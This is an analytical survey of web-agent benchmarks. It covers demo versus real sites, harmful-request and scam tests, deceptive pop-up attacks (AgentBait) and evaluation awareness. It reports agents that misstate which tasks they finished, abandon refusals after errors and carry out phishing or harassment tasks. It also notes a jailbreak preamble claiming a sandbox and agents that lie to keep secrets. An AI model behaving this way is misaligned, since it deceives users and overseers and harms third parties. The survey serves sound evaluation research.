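The published results show that the accuracy of an agent's own reports depends on the harness. GPT-5.6 Luna reported finishing every task in OpenManus, but its reports were almost accurate in OpenHands, where it reported finishing 63.8% of tasks and 62.5% were confirmed. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 87 tasks in OpenHands but did not report finishing 18 of them. Researchers who relied on these reports could mistake an effect of the harness for a difference in ability.

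### Changing how an item looks: VAF

*How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the effects of single visual changes. Its method, VAF (visual attribute factors), uses saved pages from five real sites: laptops on Amazon, headphones on eBay, hotels on Booking and Expedia, and news articles on NPR. The pages have real content, but the researchers can control them as fully as a demo site.

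The experiment changed only the presentation of the first item in each page's list. It used 48 variants in eight groups: background colour, text colour, font, text size, position on the page, size of the item's box (its "card"), sharpness, and place in the list. Four agents viewed the page through a scrollable window and clicked the item they preferred. Each agent saw each variant 50 times.

Giving an item a coloured background raised the share of runs in which the agent clicked it by an average of 11.7 percentage points. Agents also clicked larger cards more often and items further down the list less often. On the Booking page, UI-TARS 7B chose the first hotel in 18% of runs, but never after the researchers moved it to the middle. Blurring the whole card greatly reduced clicks, while blurring only the picture usually made little difference, probably because the agents relied on the text.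 Fonts and text colours had no consistent effect.

The agents differed widely, which these averages do not show. The table gives the share of runs in which each agent clicked the item, averaged over the five pages.

| Agent | Unchanged | Most-clicked variant | Least-clicked variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS 7B | 25.6% | 40.9% (24-pixel text) | 6.0% (moved to sidebar) |
| OpenAI CUA | 36.4% | 49.6% (orange background) | 5.5% (moved to sidebar) |
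| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.0% | 68.0% (card 1.5 times as large) | 6.0% (picture slightly blurred) |
| GLM-4.1v-9B | 28.0% | 77.0% (green background) | 3.0% (last in the list) |

An attribute with no consistent effect across agents can still have a large effect on one of them. For UI-TARS, the five most-clicked variants all changed the font or size of the text. Slightly blurring the picture cut Qwen3-VL's click rate from 32% to 6%, even though Yu and colleagues conclude that picture clarity has only a minor effect. GLM-4.1v clicked the item in 77% of runs with a green background but only 6% with one shade of purple.

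The best and worst of the 48 variants will look more extreme than they would in a repeat, because they rank there partly by luck. Even if no variant had any effect, up to about 48 of the 960 possible combinations of variant, page and agent would pass a 5% significance test. But chance is very unlikely to produce a fall as large as the one from 32% to 6%.

The researchers changed one card and left the cards around it unchanged, so a coloured card also stood out. The experiment shows that standing out affects an agent's choice. On a site where every card has an orange background, the colour might have no effect.

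### Fraudulent sites: ScamWorld

In ScamWorld, Wu and colleagues gave six models ordinary requests, such as booking a rental, on 363 rebuilt scam sites. They counted an agent as deceived if it took the step the scammer wanted, such as making a payment. Agents were deceived in 492 of 2,262 runs (22%), with rates ranging from 11% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 35% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In another 75% of runs, the agents stopped and warned the user. The models completed between 94% and 100% of tasks on 53 legitimate sites rebuilt in the same way, so they were not simply refusing to pay for things.

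In a separate test, the agents had to browse the same sites and report whether each was legitimate or a scam. They identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them, and mislabeled at most 9% of the legitimate sites as scams.

The two tests do not prove that the agents knew they were paying a scammer, because the question itself hints that the site may be a scam. In a further experiment with three of the models, Wu and colleagues added one sentence to the ordinary request, warning that some websites may be scams. The deception rate fell by 24 percentage points, from about a quarter of runs to a few per cent, while the completion rate on legitimate sites fell by 3 points. The models could evidently spot most of these scams when prompted to check. Telling them that their payments were real and irreversible changed the deception rate by only 1 point, which is little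 evidence that they paid because they thought the money was pretend.

Agents mentioned a specific risk before going ahead in 45% of the runs in which they were deceived. One agent questioned a $150 deposit to a private owner and then paid it, although according to the site the deposit would not count towards the rental. Agents completed 28% of scams that asked for a payment but 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

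The design of the sites affects these figures. Many real scams look normal until after the victim has paid. To give agents a fair chance, Wu and colleagues made sure that a warning sign appeared before the final step, and they had to add it on about half of the sites. Real shops that hide the fraud better could deceive agents more often.

Other features of the sites may have made detection easier. Some fake reviews and trust seals appear only on the scam sites, and removing them raised the deception rate by 5 points, although this could be chance. In 817 of the 1,700 runs in which an agent flagged a scam, it stopped before the decisive evidence appeared on screen. In those runs, the agent may have noticed a real early sign of fraud or something peculiar to the rebuilt sites.

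### Combining simple exercises: CompWoB and later work

Older research tested whether success on very small pages carries over to slightly larger ones. *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues, 2023) combined two to eight MiniWoB exercises into single tasks, with instructions linked by "and then". An agent might have to enter a password, tick a box and press Submit. The resulting benchmark, CompWoB, has 50 tasks.

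Agents that worked from written instructions and examples succeeded on 94.0% of single exercises but only 24.9% of combinations. If each part succeeded or failed independently, an agent with a 94% success rate per part would complete 88% of two-part combinations and 61% of eight-part ones. The actual average was far below 61%, although at least 30 of the 50 combinations had only two parts.

The prompts probably caused some of this drop, because their examples covered only single exercises and some prompts had special instructions for each exercise. Smaller models that Furuta and colleagues trained on many demonstrations of single exercises dropped less, from 85.4% to 54.8%. Multiplying their success rates on single exercises predicts 73% for pairs and 62% for three-part tasks, which explains more of the drop than it does for the prompted agents. When the instruction gave the steps in reverse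 order ("do B, after doing A"), the trained models' success fell further, to 31.0%, and the prompted agents' fell to 18.0%.

Most of these results come from GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 raised the best prompted agent's success rate from 28.7% to 56.0%. But *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in newer models. It extended CompWoB to 600 tasks of three to eight parts, with 100 tasks of each length. The third column below shows the success rate we would expect on eight-part tasks, given the three-part result, if every part were equally hard and each part succeeded or failed independently.

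| Model | Three parts | Eight parts, predicted | Eight parts, actual | Eight parts, after splitting the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 65% | 19% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 92% | 46% | 88% |

Both models did much worse than predicted, so each part became harder when the page contained more parts. In the last column, the agent worked on one section of the page at a time, which brought its success almost up to the prediction. This suggests that the other elements on the page were interfering with the agent. However, some of the improvement must come from other features of Li and colleagues' method, which also let the agent test its actions in a simulator, try again after failures and use its successes as examples.

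MiniWeb reports a similar result from training. Practice on single skills raised Qwen3.5-4B's success at those skills by 24.9 points on 13 sites it had not seen, but did not directly improve its success on full tasks. Pham-Dinh and colleagues had to add a planner that split each task into steps the model had practised. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes the same problem outside the browser, where accuracy on single tool calls doesn't predict success on longer tasks.

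### What demo sites leave out

According to Wang and colleagues, the CUA-GYM mocks copy the layout and main features of services such as Slack and Jira, but have no sign-in, make no calls to outside services and keep all data within one session. Payments, notifications and sharing between accounts have simple stand-ins that behave the same way every time. The mocks also lack network delays, rate limits and rare server failures.

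Each of these omissions threatens different conclusions, as do the missing bot defences and fixed content of WebPageBench's sites.

| Missing from the site | What happens instead | Conclusions at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | The agent starts with access | How often an agent can finish a whole task alone; how safely it handles passwords and security codes |
| Calls to outside services | The site only updates its own data | Whether an agent notices that an email bounced or a booking never reached the hotel |
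| Other users | Nobody else changes anything | How an agent copes when someone takes the last room or edits the same document; how it treats messages from strangers |
| Real payments | A stand-in always gives the same response | How an agent deals with a declined card; how freely it spends real money |
| Delays, rate limits and failures | The site answers quickly and reliably | How often an agent pays twice because a page was slow; how well it recovers |
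| Defences against bots | The site accepts every visit | Any success rate for public websites |
| Changing content | Pages stay the same | How long a measured success rate remains accurate |

Most of these omissions make a demo site easier, so its success rates will usually overestimate how well agents do on real services. The omissions matter less when researchers compare two versions of the same page. If neither version has a sign-in step, its absence can't explain why agents do worse on the version with a pop-up calendar. It could still affect the size of the difference, because an agent that has already taken 20 steps to sign in may handle the calendar less well.

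Some of what small demo sites leave out is easy to add. StressWeb, for instance, adds faults to clean sites. It is harder to simulate other people using the site, because the designer has to decide what they would do.

### How simple pages create artifacts

Even when a demo site includes the feature under study, its simple pages can produce results that would not occur elsewhere. These results can make an agent look better or worse than it is, or an effect look larger or smaller than it is.

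A small page has few elements, so it can understate or exaggerate the effect of a distraction. An agent that ignores its instruction and clicks at random is right half the time on a page with two buttons, but only 2% of the time on a page with 50 links. If a distraction made an agent lose track of its instruction completely, its success rate would therefore fall from nearly 100% to 50% on the small page and to 2% on the large one. In an experiment like VAF, a nearly empty page could instead exaggerate the effect, because one coloured item is more noticeable among three plain ones than among the banners, badges and advertisements of a busy shop.

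**Short page text.** A sentence warning of a non-refundable fee is easier to miss on a page of 3,000 words than on a page of 30. ScamWorld's runs were also short, averaging between 2.6 and 3.5 actions, and deceived agents typically paid within two actions of first seeing the warning sign. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how agents handle warnings they read 40 pages earlier. But the amount of text may matter less than its arrangement. Across the CompWoB tasks, success was lower when the instruction was longer (a correlation of −0.58) and when the page's elements were more deeply nested (−0.43). The total length of the page's code was less strongly correlated with success.

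If a page's only button is "Confirm", an agent that hasn't understood the task will still click the right thing. The page can also make an agent look reckless by giving it no way to compare prices, contact the seller or save the order for later. In studies of whether agents refuse harmful requests, the only alternative to the harmful click may be to give up. Wu and colleagues partly tested this problem by telling Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash that they could consult other websites. Neither did so in 100 runs, which suggests that a lack of alternatives was not the main reason these two models paid scammers.

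**Familiar layouts.** If a mock site closely copies a famous one, a model may succeed by following a route it learned in training, and it would then succeed less often on an unfamiliar site with the same controls. WebPageBench reduces this risk by using invented names. However, some of its neutral page names begin with "bench", which could allow a model to recognise that it is in a benchmark. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, and it could change how cautiously the model behaves.

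Many recent demo sites may also resemble each other. Coding agents wrote the software for MiniWeb and the CUA-GYM mocks, and a coding assistant created missing pages for ScamWorld. Pages may be easier for a language model to use when a similar model wrote them. None of these studies tests this, and a comparison with sites written by people would be useful.

### Whether a handful of sites is enough

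VAF used five pages and WebPageBench has six sites, all of which the researchers chose. Such a small and selective sample arguably can't support conclusions about the web as a whole.

Experimenters can reply that showing a cause does not require a representative sample. If an agent clicks a card far more often when only the card's background has changed, then the background affected its choice, even if the experiment used only one page. Likewise, ScamWorld's sites need not represent all fraud to show that agents sometimes pay scammers they would identify if asked. Good judgement in conversation therefore does not guarantee good judgement in a browser.

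This is a good reply to the objection that a small study can't show anything, but it supports only the claim that an effect can happen, not an estimate of how often it does. Across all six models, ScamWorld's deception rate was 34% for investment fraud and 7% for attempts to steal login details. A collection with equal numbers of each would average about 20%, and one with nine login scams for every investment scam would average about 10%. Wu and colleagues chose sites to cover many types of fraud in many languages, so the overall rate of 22% depends on their selection and doesn't estimate the risk on the web.

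Experiments on small websites can't establish that something has no effect. An agent might be unaffected by fonts on five well-designed pages but struggle on a page with tiny grey text. When a change does cause a difference, it can do so only in combination with a condition that real sites may not share, such as a nearly empty page that makes the changed item stand out.

More runs do not solve these problems, because fifty runs per page still cover only five pages. If an effect were equally likely to be positive or negative on any page, it would go in the same direction on all five by chance one time in 16. Agreement across the five pages is therefore suggestive but weak evidence for a rule about websites in general, even if the pages had been a random sample.

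Tests on other sites are more informative, and they show that at least some of what a model learns on artificial pages is useful on real ones. After practice on MiniWeb's small sites, and with the planner's help, Qwen3.5-4B improved by 9.3 points on WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, and by 16.1 and 20.0 points on two live-web benchmarks. This practice also worked better than training on the same amount of data from examples of complete live-web tasks.

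The CUA-GYM results are less clear. Training on its mock websites and on desktop programs raised two models' scores by 7.6 and 10.4 points on a set of desktop tasks, but by only 3.7 and 2.0 points on WebArena. WebArena has only 812 tasks, so chance could explain gains that small.

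## The same test run on demo pages and on real pages

The most direct way to check a result from a demo website is to give the same agent the same task on the real site that the demo imitates. Two safety studies do this or come close. One gives the agent harmful user requests, and the other gives it ordinary requests on pages that contain deceptive content.

### Harmful requests in a chat, on demo sites and on real sites

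In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) took ten harmful requests from an earlier study of browser agents. The requests covered phishing, harassment, misinformation, fraud and similar abuses. They gave each request to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o three times as an ordinary chatbot, three times as a web agent in the OpenHands harness on demo sites that imitate services such as Gmail, Instagram and LinkedIn, and three times as the same agent on the real services.

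Human evaluators sorted the runs into clear refusals, where the model declined and stopped; soft refusals, where it declined at some point but still took at least one action; and runs with no refusal. Some runs with no refusal contained a complete harmful plan, which the evaluators followed to check that it would work. In some of those runs, the agent completed the harmful task.

| Outcome | Chatbot | Agent on demo sites | Agent on real sites |
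|---|---|---|---|
| Clear refusal | 100% (30 runs) | 53.3% (16) | 10.0% (3) |
| Soft refusal | 0% | 0% | 23.3% (7) |
| No refusal | 0% | 46.7% (14) | 66.7% (20) |
| Workable harmful plan | 0% | 33.3% (10) | 30.0% (9) |
| Completed harmful task | not possible | 33.3% (10) | 3.3% (1) |

When the model moves from a chat to a browser, clear refusals fall by 47 percentage points on the demo sites and by 90 on the real ones. Completed harmful tasks rise from zero to 33% on the demo sites and to 3% on the real ones. A researcher who used only the demo sites would have underestimated the browser's effect on refusals by about half and overestimated its effect on completed harm tenfold. The effect on workable harmful plans is almost the same on both kinds of site.

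The paper's headline "jailbreak rate", 0% for the chatbot and 46.6% for the agent, counts every demo-site run without a refusal. The agent's rate on real sites, counted the same way, is 66.7%. The better figures for how much damage the agent did are 33.3% on the demo sites and 3.3% on real sites.

Almost all of the fall in completed harm comes from the last stage of the task, when the agent carries out its plan. The agent carried out all ten of its workable plans on the demo sites but only one of nine on the real sites. Chiang and colleagues attribute this to the agent's difficulty navigating real pages, which are more complex. A more capable agent would not be limited in this way. If it carried out all nine of the same plans, its rate of completed harm on real sites would be 30%, close to the demo figure. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the 3.3% rate on real sites is probably the most out-of-date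 number in the table.

The one completed task on a real service is also a reminder of why researchers use demo sites for this kind of test.

### Which parts of the agent weaken refusals

Chiang and colleagues also built the agent up in stages to see which changes reduced refusals. Putting the user's request into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, reduced clear refusals from 100% to 93.3%. When the model was also given a list of permitted browser actions, refusals fell to 83.3% if it had to plan all its actions in advance and to 73.3% if it chose them one at a time. Refusals fell to 53.3% when the agent also received a running record of pages and earlier actions from a working browser.

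No single step is statistically significant at the 5% level, even if all 30 runs count as independent. The total fall from 30 refusals to 16 is much harder to explain by chance. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about any single component than about the overall drop in refusals from the chatbot to the complete agent.

One of the null results may be a ceiling effect. When the request appeared only in the user's message, adding the list of actions left refusals at 100%, and Chiang and colleagues conclude that the list alone makes no significant difference. But when the request was in the system prompt, the list and step-by-step choice lowered refusals by 1.6 in log-odds. If the chatbot's true refusal rate was 99%, an effect of the same size would have lowered it to about 95%, and 30 runs would still have produced 30 refusals about one time in five.

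The harness also rewrites the user's request before the agent acts on it. In one example, a request to trick someone into revealing private information by email became an instruction to visit the email site and summarise its features. An agent that accepts the rewritten instruction hasn't agreed to anything harmful. When Chiang and colleagues turned rewriting off, clear refusals on the demo sites rose from 16 runs to 20, while completed harmful tasks stayed at 10. The increase could be due to chance, but it shows how a refusal rate can change without changing the number of harmful tasks completed.

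Evidence beyond this small study also supports the broader finding that models refuse less as agents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, cite AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark of harmful requests. The models tested usually refused these requests in a chat but often carried them out as agents with tools, even without a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat a model's safety training). The browser-agent study that supplied Chiang and colleagues' requests and demo sites reported a similar result in 2024.

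Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give four reasons to expect a gap. An agent receives long, messy inputs instead of a short description that highlights the moral issue. It can combine many small actions, each of which may look harmless. It gets feedback over many steps. Its harness adds memory and prompts for planning. They call the evidence preliminary, and some of it concerns ability rather than safety. For example, they cite a result that tools made a model more accurate on questions about dates, which does not show that tools make a model more willing to cause harm.

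Two assumptions behind many safety tests are that a model's answers predict what it does inside a harness and that its behaviour in one situation predicts its behaviour in others. Chiang and colleagues' results cast doubt on both for GPT-4o, which gave clear refusals less often in a browser than in chat, and less often on real sites than on demo sites.

### Thirty runs of ten requests

Each condition has ten requests run three times each, so its 30 runs give as much information as between 10 and 30 independent runs. The table gives approximate 95% intervals, in percentage points, calculated for 10 and for 30 independent runs. "Any refusal" combines clear and soft refusals.

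| Outcome | Change from demo to real sites | Interval if all 30 runs are independent | Interval if they are worth only 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear refusal | −43 | −64 to −23 | −79 to −7 |
| Any refusal | −20 | −45 to 5 | −63 to 23 |
| Workable harmful plan | −3 | −27 to 20 | −44 to 37 |
| Completed harmful task | −30 | −48 to −12 | −61 to 1 |

Even the pessimistic calculation shows a fall in clear refusals, though the fall could be anywhere from trivial to very large. The same calculation narrowly fails to establish a fall in completed harm. The rates of harmful plans were similar, but this is weak evidence that the setting makes no difference to planning, because the interval includes large changes in either direction.

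Both conditions used the same ten requests, which should make the comparison more precise than these intervals suggest. A sign test, which counts how many requests moved in each direction, is a rough way to account for this. With three runs per request, the loss of 13 clear refusals must involve at least five requests. If exactly five changed, all in the same direction, the *p*-value is 0.06, and if all ten did, it is 0.002. The loss of nine completed tasks could involve as few as three requests (*p* = 0.25) or as many as nine (*p* = 0.004). The published percentages combine the results for all ten requests, so they don't show which of these *p*-values applies.

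The chatbot's true rate of compliance is also uncertain, despite its perfect record. If its 30 runs without a failure were independent, the rate could still be as high as 10%. If they provide only as much information as ten independent runs, it could be as high as 26%.

### Why agents refused less often on real sites

GPT-4o gave clear refusals far less often on real sites than on demo pages. Chiang and colleagues had expected the opposite, because earlier research had found that models comply more readily with a harmful request when it is presented as fiction, such as a scene for a film. An agent that recognised a website as fake might similarly treat the request as harmless.

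This is evidence that leniency isn't the main influence on refusals. Leniency may still raise refusals, because real sites differ from the demos in other ways that could reduce them by a larger amount.

One such difference is the number of errors. All seven soft refusals occurred on real sites. According to Chiang and colleagues, agents usually abandoned a refusal after an error, such as a failed login or a button they could not find, then changed their plan and carried on. The demo sites were easier to use, so agents had fewer occasions to do this. If soft refusals count as refusals, the fall from demo to real sites is 20 points instead of 43 and could be due to chance.

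Some agents on real sites may also never have reached the point at which they would refuse. Posting abuse on a social network requires signing in first, which is harmless. An agent that gets stuck at the login page counts as not having refused, even if it would have declined to write the abusive message. On the real sites, 11 of the 20 runs without a refusal never produced a workable harmful plan, compared with 4 of 14 on the demo sites. This explanation would account for the lower refusal rate on real sites even if agents were no more willing to cause harm there, and it fits the nearly equal rates of harmful plans.

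The wording of the prompt is another problem. The sample inputs in the paper begin with a jailbreak that tells the model to set aside its moral objections and that it is in a sandbox where its actions affect nobody. If every run included this text, agents on the real sites were also told that nothing was at stake, which makes the experiment a poor test of how a model behaves when it believes a site is real.

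Chiang and colleagues conclude that demo sites make harmful tasks easier to complete but don't in themselves encourage harmful intent. The figures for plans and completed tasks support this, but they don't explain the refusals.

### Deceptive pages on simple and complex sites

*When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from ScamWorld's, tested agents given ordinary requests. In its attack, AgentBait, a page urges the agent to take an extra, risky step during its task. For example, a survey might promise a prize in exchange for a bank card number. Other pages ask for personal details, camera access, or the download of an unknown file.

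The main experiment used 500 tasks on simplified pages for shopping, job applications, travel, surveys and email. Five open-source harnesses were run on these tasks, all with GPT-4o. The attacks succeeded in 67.5% of runs on average, from 62.6% to 72.0% depending on the harness.

Wu and colleagues then copied pages from 26 real websites onto their own machines and added pop-ups based on four combinations of persuasion and goal that had worked well. The resulting 104 test pages had the complexity of real ones, but they ran locally, so the agents did not have to deal with the live services.

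The attacks succeeded somewhat less often on these pages. The paper reports a 12.4% decrease without specifying whether this means percentage points or a relative reduction. Percentage points are more likely, because the paper also uses a plain "%" for other point differences between success rates and labels proportional reductions "relative". Starting from the overall average success rate of 67.5%, the decrease would give 55.1% if measured in points or 59.1% if relative. But these four attacks were among the most successful, so their starting rate was probably higher.

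Wu and colleagues attribute the decrease to agents' difficulties with complex pages, not to greater caution. Agent-E sometimes went to an unrelated site. In 9.6% of cases, SeeAct chose the right action but could not match it to the right element. To exclude such failures, Wu and colleagues divided successful attacks by the total of successful attacks and refusals. The resulting rate was above 70% for every harness on the copied pages, and the published counts give an average of about 74% on the simplified pages. Agents that got far enough to fall for the deception or refuse it therefore behaved much the same on both kinds of page.

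Some of the 12.4-point decrease may have come from the timing of the pop-ups and not from the pages around them. On the copied pages, pop-ups appeared only after the agent had carried out the original task, such as clicking a search button. In a separate test on the simplified pages, attacks succeeded 54.4% of the time when the pop-up appeared as the page loaded, but 36.0% when it appeared after the agent had done something. Most of this gap came from one harness, Skyvern, where the success rate fell from 72% to 8%.

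In both AgentBait and the harmful-request study, fewer harmful outcomes occurred on complex pages, but largely because the agent could not operate the page. Refusals became much rarer on Chiang and colleagues' real sites but seem to have remained about as common on Wu and colleagues' copies. This may be because the user asks for harm in one study, while the page hides it in the other. Another possible reason is that a local copy lacks some of the login failures and other errors after which GPT-4o tended to stop refusing.

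Both comparisons use GPT-4o, so they can't show how large the gap is for current models, though the 2026 models tested in ScamWorld still fell for fraud on rebuilt sites. Better navigation should shrink the gap in completed harm, while its effect on refusals is harder to predict. An agent that navigates better will meet fewer errors that lead it to abandon a refusal, but it will also get past the login page more often and face the harmful step.

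### How a model can tell that a site is a test

GPT-4o's written reasoning shows that it sometimes noticed that a site was a demo. It described one page as "a mock-up of a Gmail interface" and another as Gmail-like. These pages had an address line, a subject line, a message box and a "Send" button, but little else that Gmail users would expect. A site's address or page names can also reveal that it is a demo, as in WebPageBench. Chiang and colleagues present the GPT-4o examples as support for a hypothesis and do not report how often the model noticed.

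*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) uses a simulated office chat to show that such cases are hard to count. Four employees have their AI agents divide up two jobs. Two of the employees privately refuse to work with a colleague because of past harassment, and their agents must not reveal this. When the others ask for a reason, an agent cannot be honest, keep the secret and get its employee the preferred job all at once. The main experiment has 70 runs with seven open-weight models and five agents in each run, or 350 agents in total.

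Taraz and colleagues labelled evaluation awareness in several steps:

1. A language model read the agents' reasoning and flagged 140 of the 350 agents as aware or possibly aware.
2. A second model listed 3,768 relevant sentences from those agents.
3. A further check removed sentences that were simply true within the simulated office. An agent that refers to a colleague's AI assistant, for example, is describing its situation correctly.

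Of the sentences checked, 1,417 (38%) passed the last check. Ninety agents (26%) counted as suspecting a test, because they treated the situation, the people or the data as invented. Another 38 (11%) noticed only that the environment was simulated, usually because the clock moved forward each time they used a tool. Without the last check, the share of aware agents would have been 40%.

The rate depends heavily on the model. Two DeepSeek models accounted for 71 of the 90 agents and suspected a test in 74% and 68% of cases. The other five models did so in 2% to 18% of cases. One model may therefore recognize a demo site as a test when another does not.

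Written reasoning is also an incomplete record. A model may recognise a test without writing that down, and the developers of many commercial models don't publish the models' full reasoning. Taraz and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute incident report on the opposite error, in which agents acting on the real internet repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation. Moving a test to a real website therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will believe the website is real.

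### Recognising a test and behaving differently because of it

An agent may recognise a test and still do what it would have done anyway. In the office experiment, 41 agents had a secret to protect and suspected a test, and 34 of them (83%) made false or misleading statements. Of the 89 comparable agents that showed no awareness of a test, 66 (74%) did so.

Taraz and colleagues conclude that suspicion does not change whether an agent deceives. They also claim that their data rule out a large effect, which is too strong. If the agents are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference in deception rates runs from about −6 to 23 percentage points. In terms of odds, suspicion could have reduced the odds of deception by a third or multiplied them by four. Deception was also so common that a ceiling effect is possible. The agents were not fully independent, because the two competing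 for the same job influenced each other.

The agents being compared also differ in other respects. Most of those that suspected a test were DeepSeek models, which deceived at a high rate whether or not they were suspicious. An agent that reasons at length before lying also has more opportunities to mention a test, so lying and mentioning a test could occur together without one causing the other.

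An average effect of zero could even result from two opposite effects that cancel out. One model might be less careful after concluding that nobody can be hurt, while another might be more careful after concluding that it is being graded. One agent in the office experiment reasoned that it was probably expected to keep the secret, so recognizing the test may have made it more discreet.

To find out whether recognizing a test changes how agents behave, researchers have to vary that recognition deliberately. Telling ScamWorld's agents that their payments were real made almost no difference, but a model that can see signs of a test on the page may not believe what the prompt says.

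A stronger experiment would compare two versions of one demo site that work identically. One version would keep the features that suggest it is fake, such as an odd address and a nearly empty inbox, and the other would replace them with convincing ones. Researchers could check the agent's reasoning to see whether the convincing version made it less suspicious, then compare refusals. Harder navigation could not explain any difference, as it could if they compared a demo site with the real Gmail. The extra messages in a convincing inbox might still distract the agent, so they would need to be irrelevant to the task.

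### Looking real and working like the real site

Better copies might narrow the gap between demo and real results, but a copy can be good in one respect and poor in another. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *WebAnything*, measured appearance and function separately. Their system explores a real website through a browser, records its pages and what happens after each action, and writes a working local copy from these records. A separate checker tests the copy and sends errors back for repair. The system has produced 244 copies.

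Five of these sites also have copies in WebHarbor, a collection people built with the help of coding agents. Xie and colleagues compared the two sets.

| Measure | WebAnything | WebHarbor |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel similarity to the original (maximum 1) | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Match with the original's text (maximum 1) | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| Pages judged closer to the original overall (of 14, two tied) | 12 | 0 |
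| Function tests passed (of 30) | 19 | 23 |

The text comparison is less reliable than the others because the original pages and the copies did not run their scripts under the same conditions. The human judges, however, did not know which copy was which, and they clearly found that WebAnything's copies look more like the originals. Those copies passed fewer tests of navigation, search, forms and other functions. Most of the failures came from missing or blocked functions, since 19 of the 20 tests that could run on them succeeded.

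A difference of four tests in 30 could easily be chance, so it does not establish that WebHarbor's copies work better. The comparison does show that one system's copies can look much better than another's without working any better. In a separate comparison on five other copies, WebAnything passed 29 of 33 function tests, while a rival system, VeriEnv, passed 21.

A demo page's appearance matters most in studies of evaluation awareness and in studies like VAF, where the agent chooses between items by how they look. Its function matters more when measuring completion rates, or refusals that an agent abandons after an error. For example, failed logins led to many of GPT-4o's reversals. A copy of a social network that looked identical to the original but accepted any password would not have produced those failures.

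### Whether demo scores predict real ones

Yuan and colleagues argue that clean, controlled sites systematically overstate how robust agents are. In Chiang and colleagues' study, task completion fell from 33% on demo pages to 3% on real ones, which is consistent with this claim, although those tasks were harmful. The demo pages made GPT-4o look more dangerous than it was when measured by completed harm, but safer when measured by clear refusals, so no single correction would fix both scores.

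Yuan and colleagues also tested the stage of WebForge that repairs the generated sites and adds pop-ups and delays. In a version of the system with simpler planning, this stage raised the share of tasks that passed the final check from 51.4% to 59.5%, but that check tests only whether a task can be solved.

Evidence from training is encouraging but indirect. After Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on runs from their copies, it completed 31 of 91 tasks on REAL, a benchmark of simulated versions of real sites, up from 22. Its success rate on a corrected version of WebArena rose from 16.4% to 29.7%. Training on the copies evidently helped it on other sites, but an agent can improve on two kinds of site and still score far higher on one than the other.

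Testing whether demo scores predict real ones would require running many different agents on matched demo and real sites. The results could show whether each agent scores about the same on both and whether the agents rank in the same order. A company choosing between agents may need only the ranking, but one deciding whether an agent is safe enough to release needs scores that are accurate.

Faults in a harness can distort results on both kinds of page. On AgentBait's simplified pages, LiteWebAgent was the easiest harness to deceive, at 72.0%. On the copies of real pages, it frequently crashed on text containing Chinese characters or a pound sign. The crashes stopped attacks from succeeding, which made the agent look safer until someone fixed the bug.

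## WebArena and other self-hosted copies of real sites

Compared with a demo suite, WebArena adds large catalogues, deep menus, changes that last and tasks that span several sites.

### What a full copy adds

A simple request can become a long task on a large site. An agent can quickly look through all 42 products in WebPageBench's marketplace, but WebArena's shop has far more. *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds harder tasks for WebArena's sites. One is to find the shop's highest-rated home audio product between $1,000 and $4,999.99. GPT-5 answered before it had looked at all the relevant pages.

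Menus cause similar trouble. Another task was to work out the average rating of every bra in the shop's records. The administration portal has a page for this under Reports > Reviews > By Products, but GPT-5 went to Marketing > User Content > All Reviews instead and failed.

Changes to a site also stay in its database. This makes the site more realistic, but Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *WebArena-Pro* that one task's changes can affect the next unless the tester resets the site in between.

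Zhou and colleagues illustrate WebArena with a task that uses three sites. The agent has to plan an efficient route around Pittsburgh's art museums and write it into the README file of one of the user's GitLab repositories.

The agent starts by finding the museums on Wikipedia. If it overlooks one, no later page shows an error, and the route will be incomplete. It then has to locate each museum on the map and choose an order. For five museums, it must look up and remember ten distances. Miyai and colleagues found that searching the map for "cafe near NYU" works but "Starbucks near NYU" doesn't, because a type of place has to come before the word "near". The agent then has to open the right repository, edit the file and save the change. The scoring program checks the contents of that repository, so the agent fails the task if it saves a correct route in a different one.

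A demo suite could test an encyclopedia, a map and a text editor separately, and an agent might pass all three tests. But the tests wouldn't show whether it can carry a list of museums from one site to another, or whether it checks the finished route against that list.

Tasks that span several sites are rare even in WebArena. *WebOperator* (2025) reports only 48 among the 812 tasks (6%), so an agent can fail most of these 48 and still get a high overall score.

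### Scores from 2023 to 2026

Published success rates on WebArena have risen about fivefold since its launch.

| Date | System | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4, WebArena's own harness | 14.4% |
| 2025 | Operator | 58.1% |
| 2025 | CUGA, a harness for business use | 61.7% |
| January 2026 | ColorBrowserAgent | 71.2% |
| January 2026 | OpAgent | 71.6% |
| July 2026 | Qwen-UI-Agent, 27 billion parameters | 73.6% |

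The later figures come from *OpAgent* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026), *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026) and the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026). The best agents now complete close to the 78% of tasks that the students completed at launch.

WebArena can no longer rank the best systems. The three scores from 2026 are only 2.4 points apart, but with 812 tasks, a score of about 72% has a 95% margin of error of roughly 3 points either way. The true margin is wider, because many tasks share a template and agents' scores vary from run to run.

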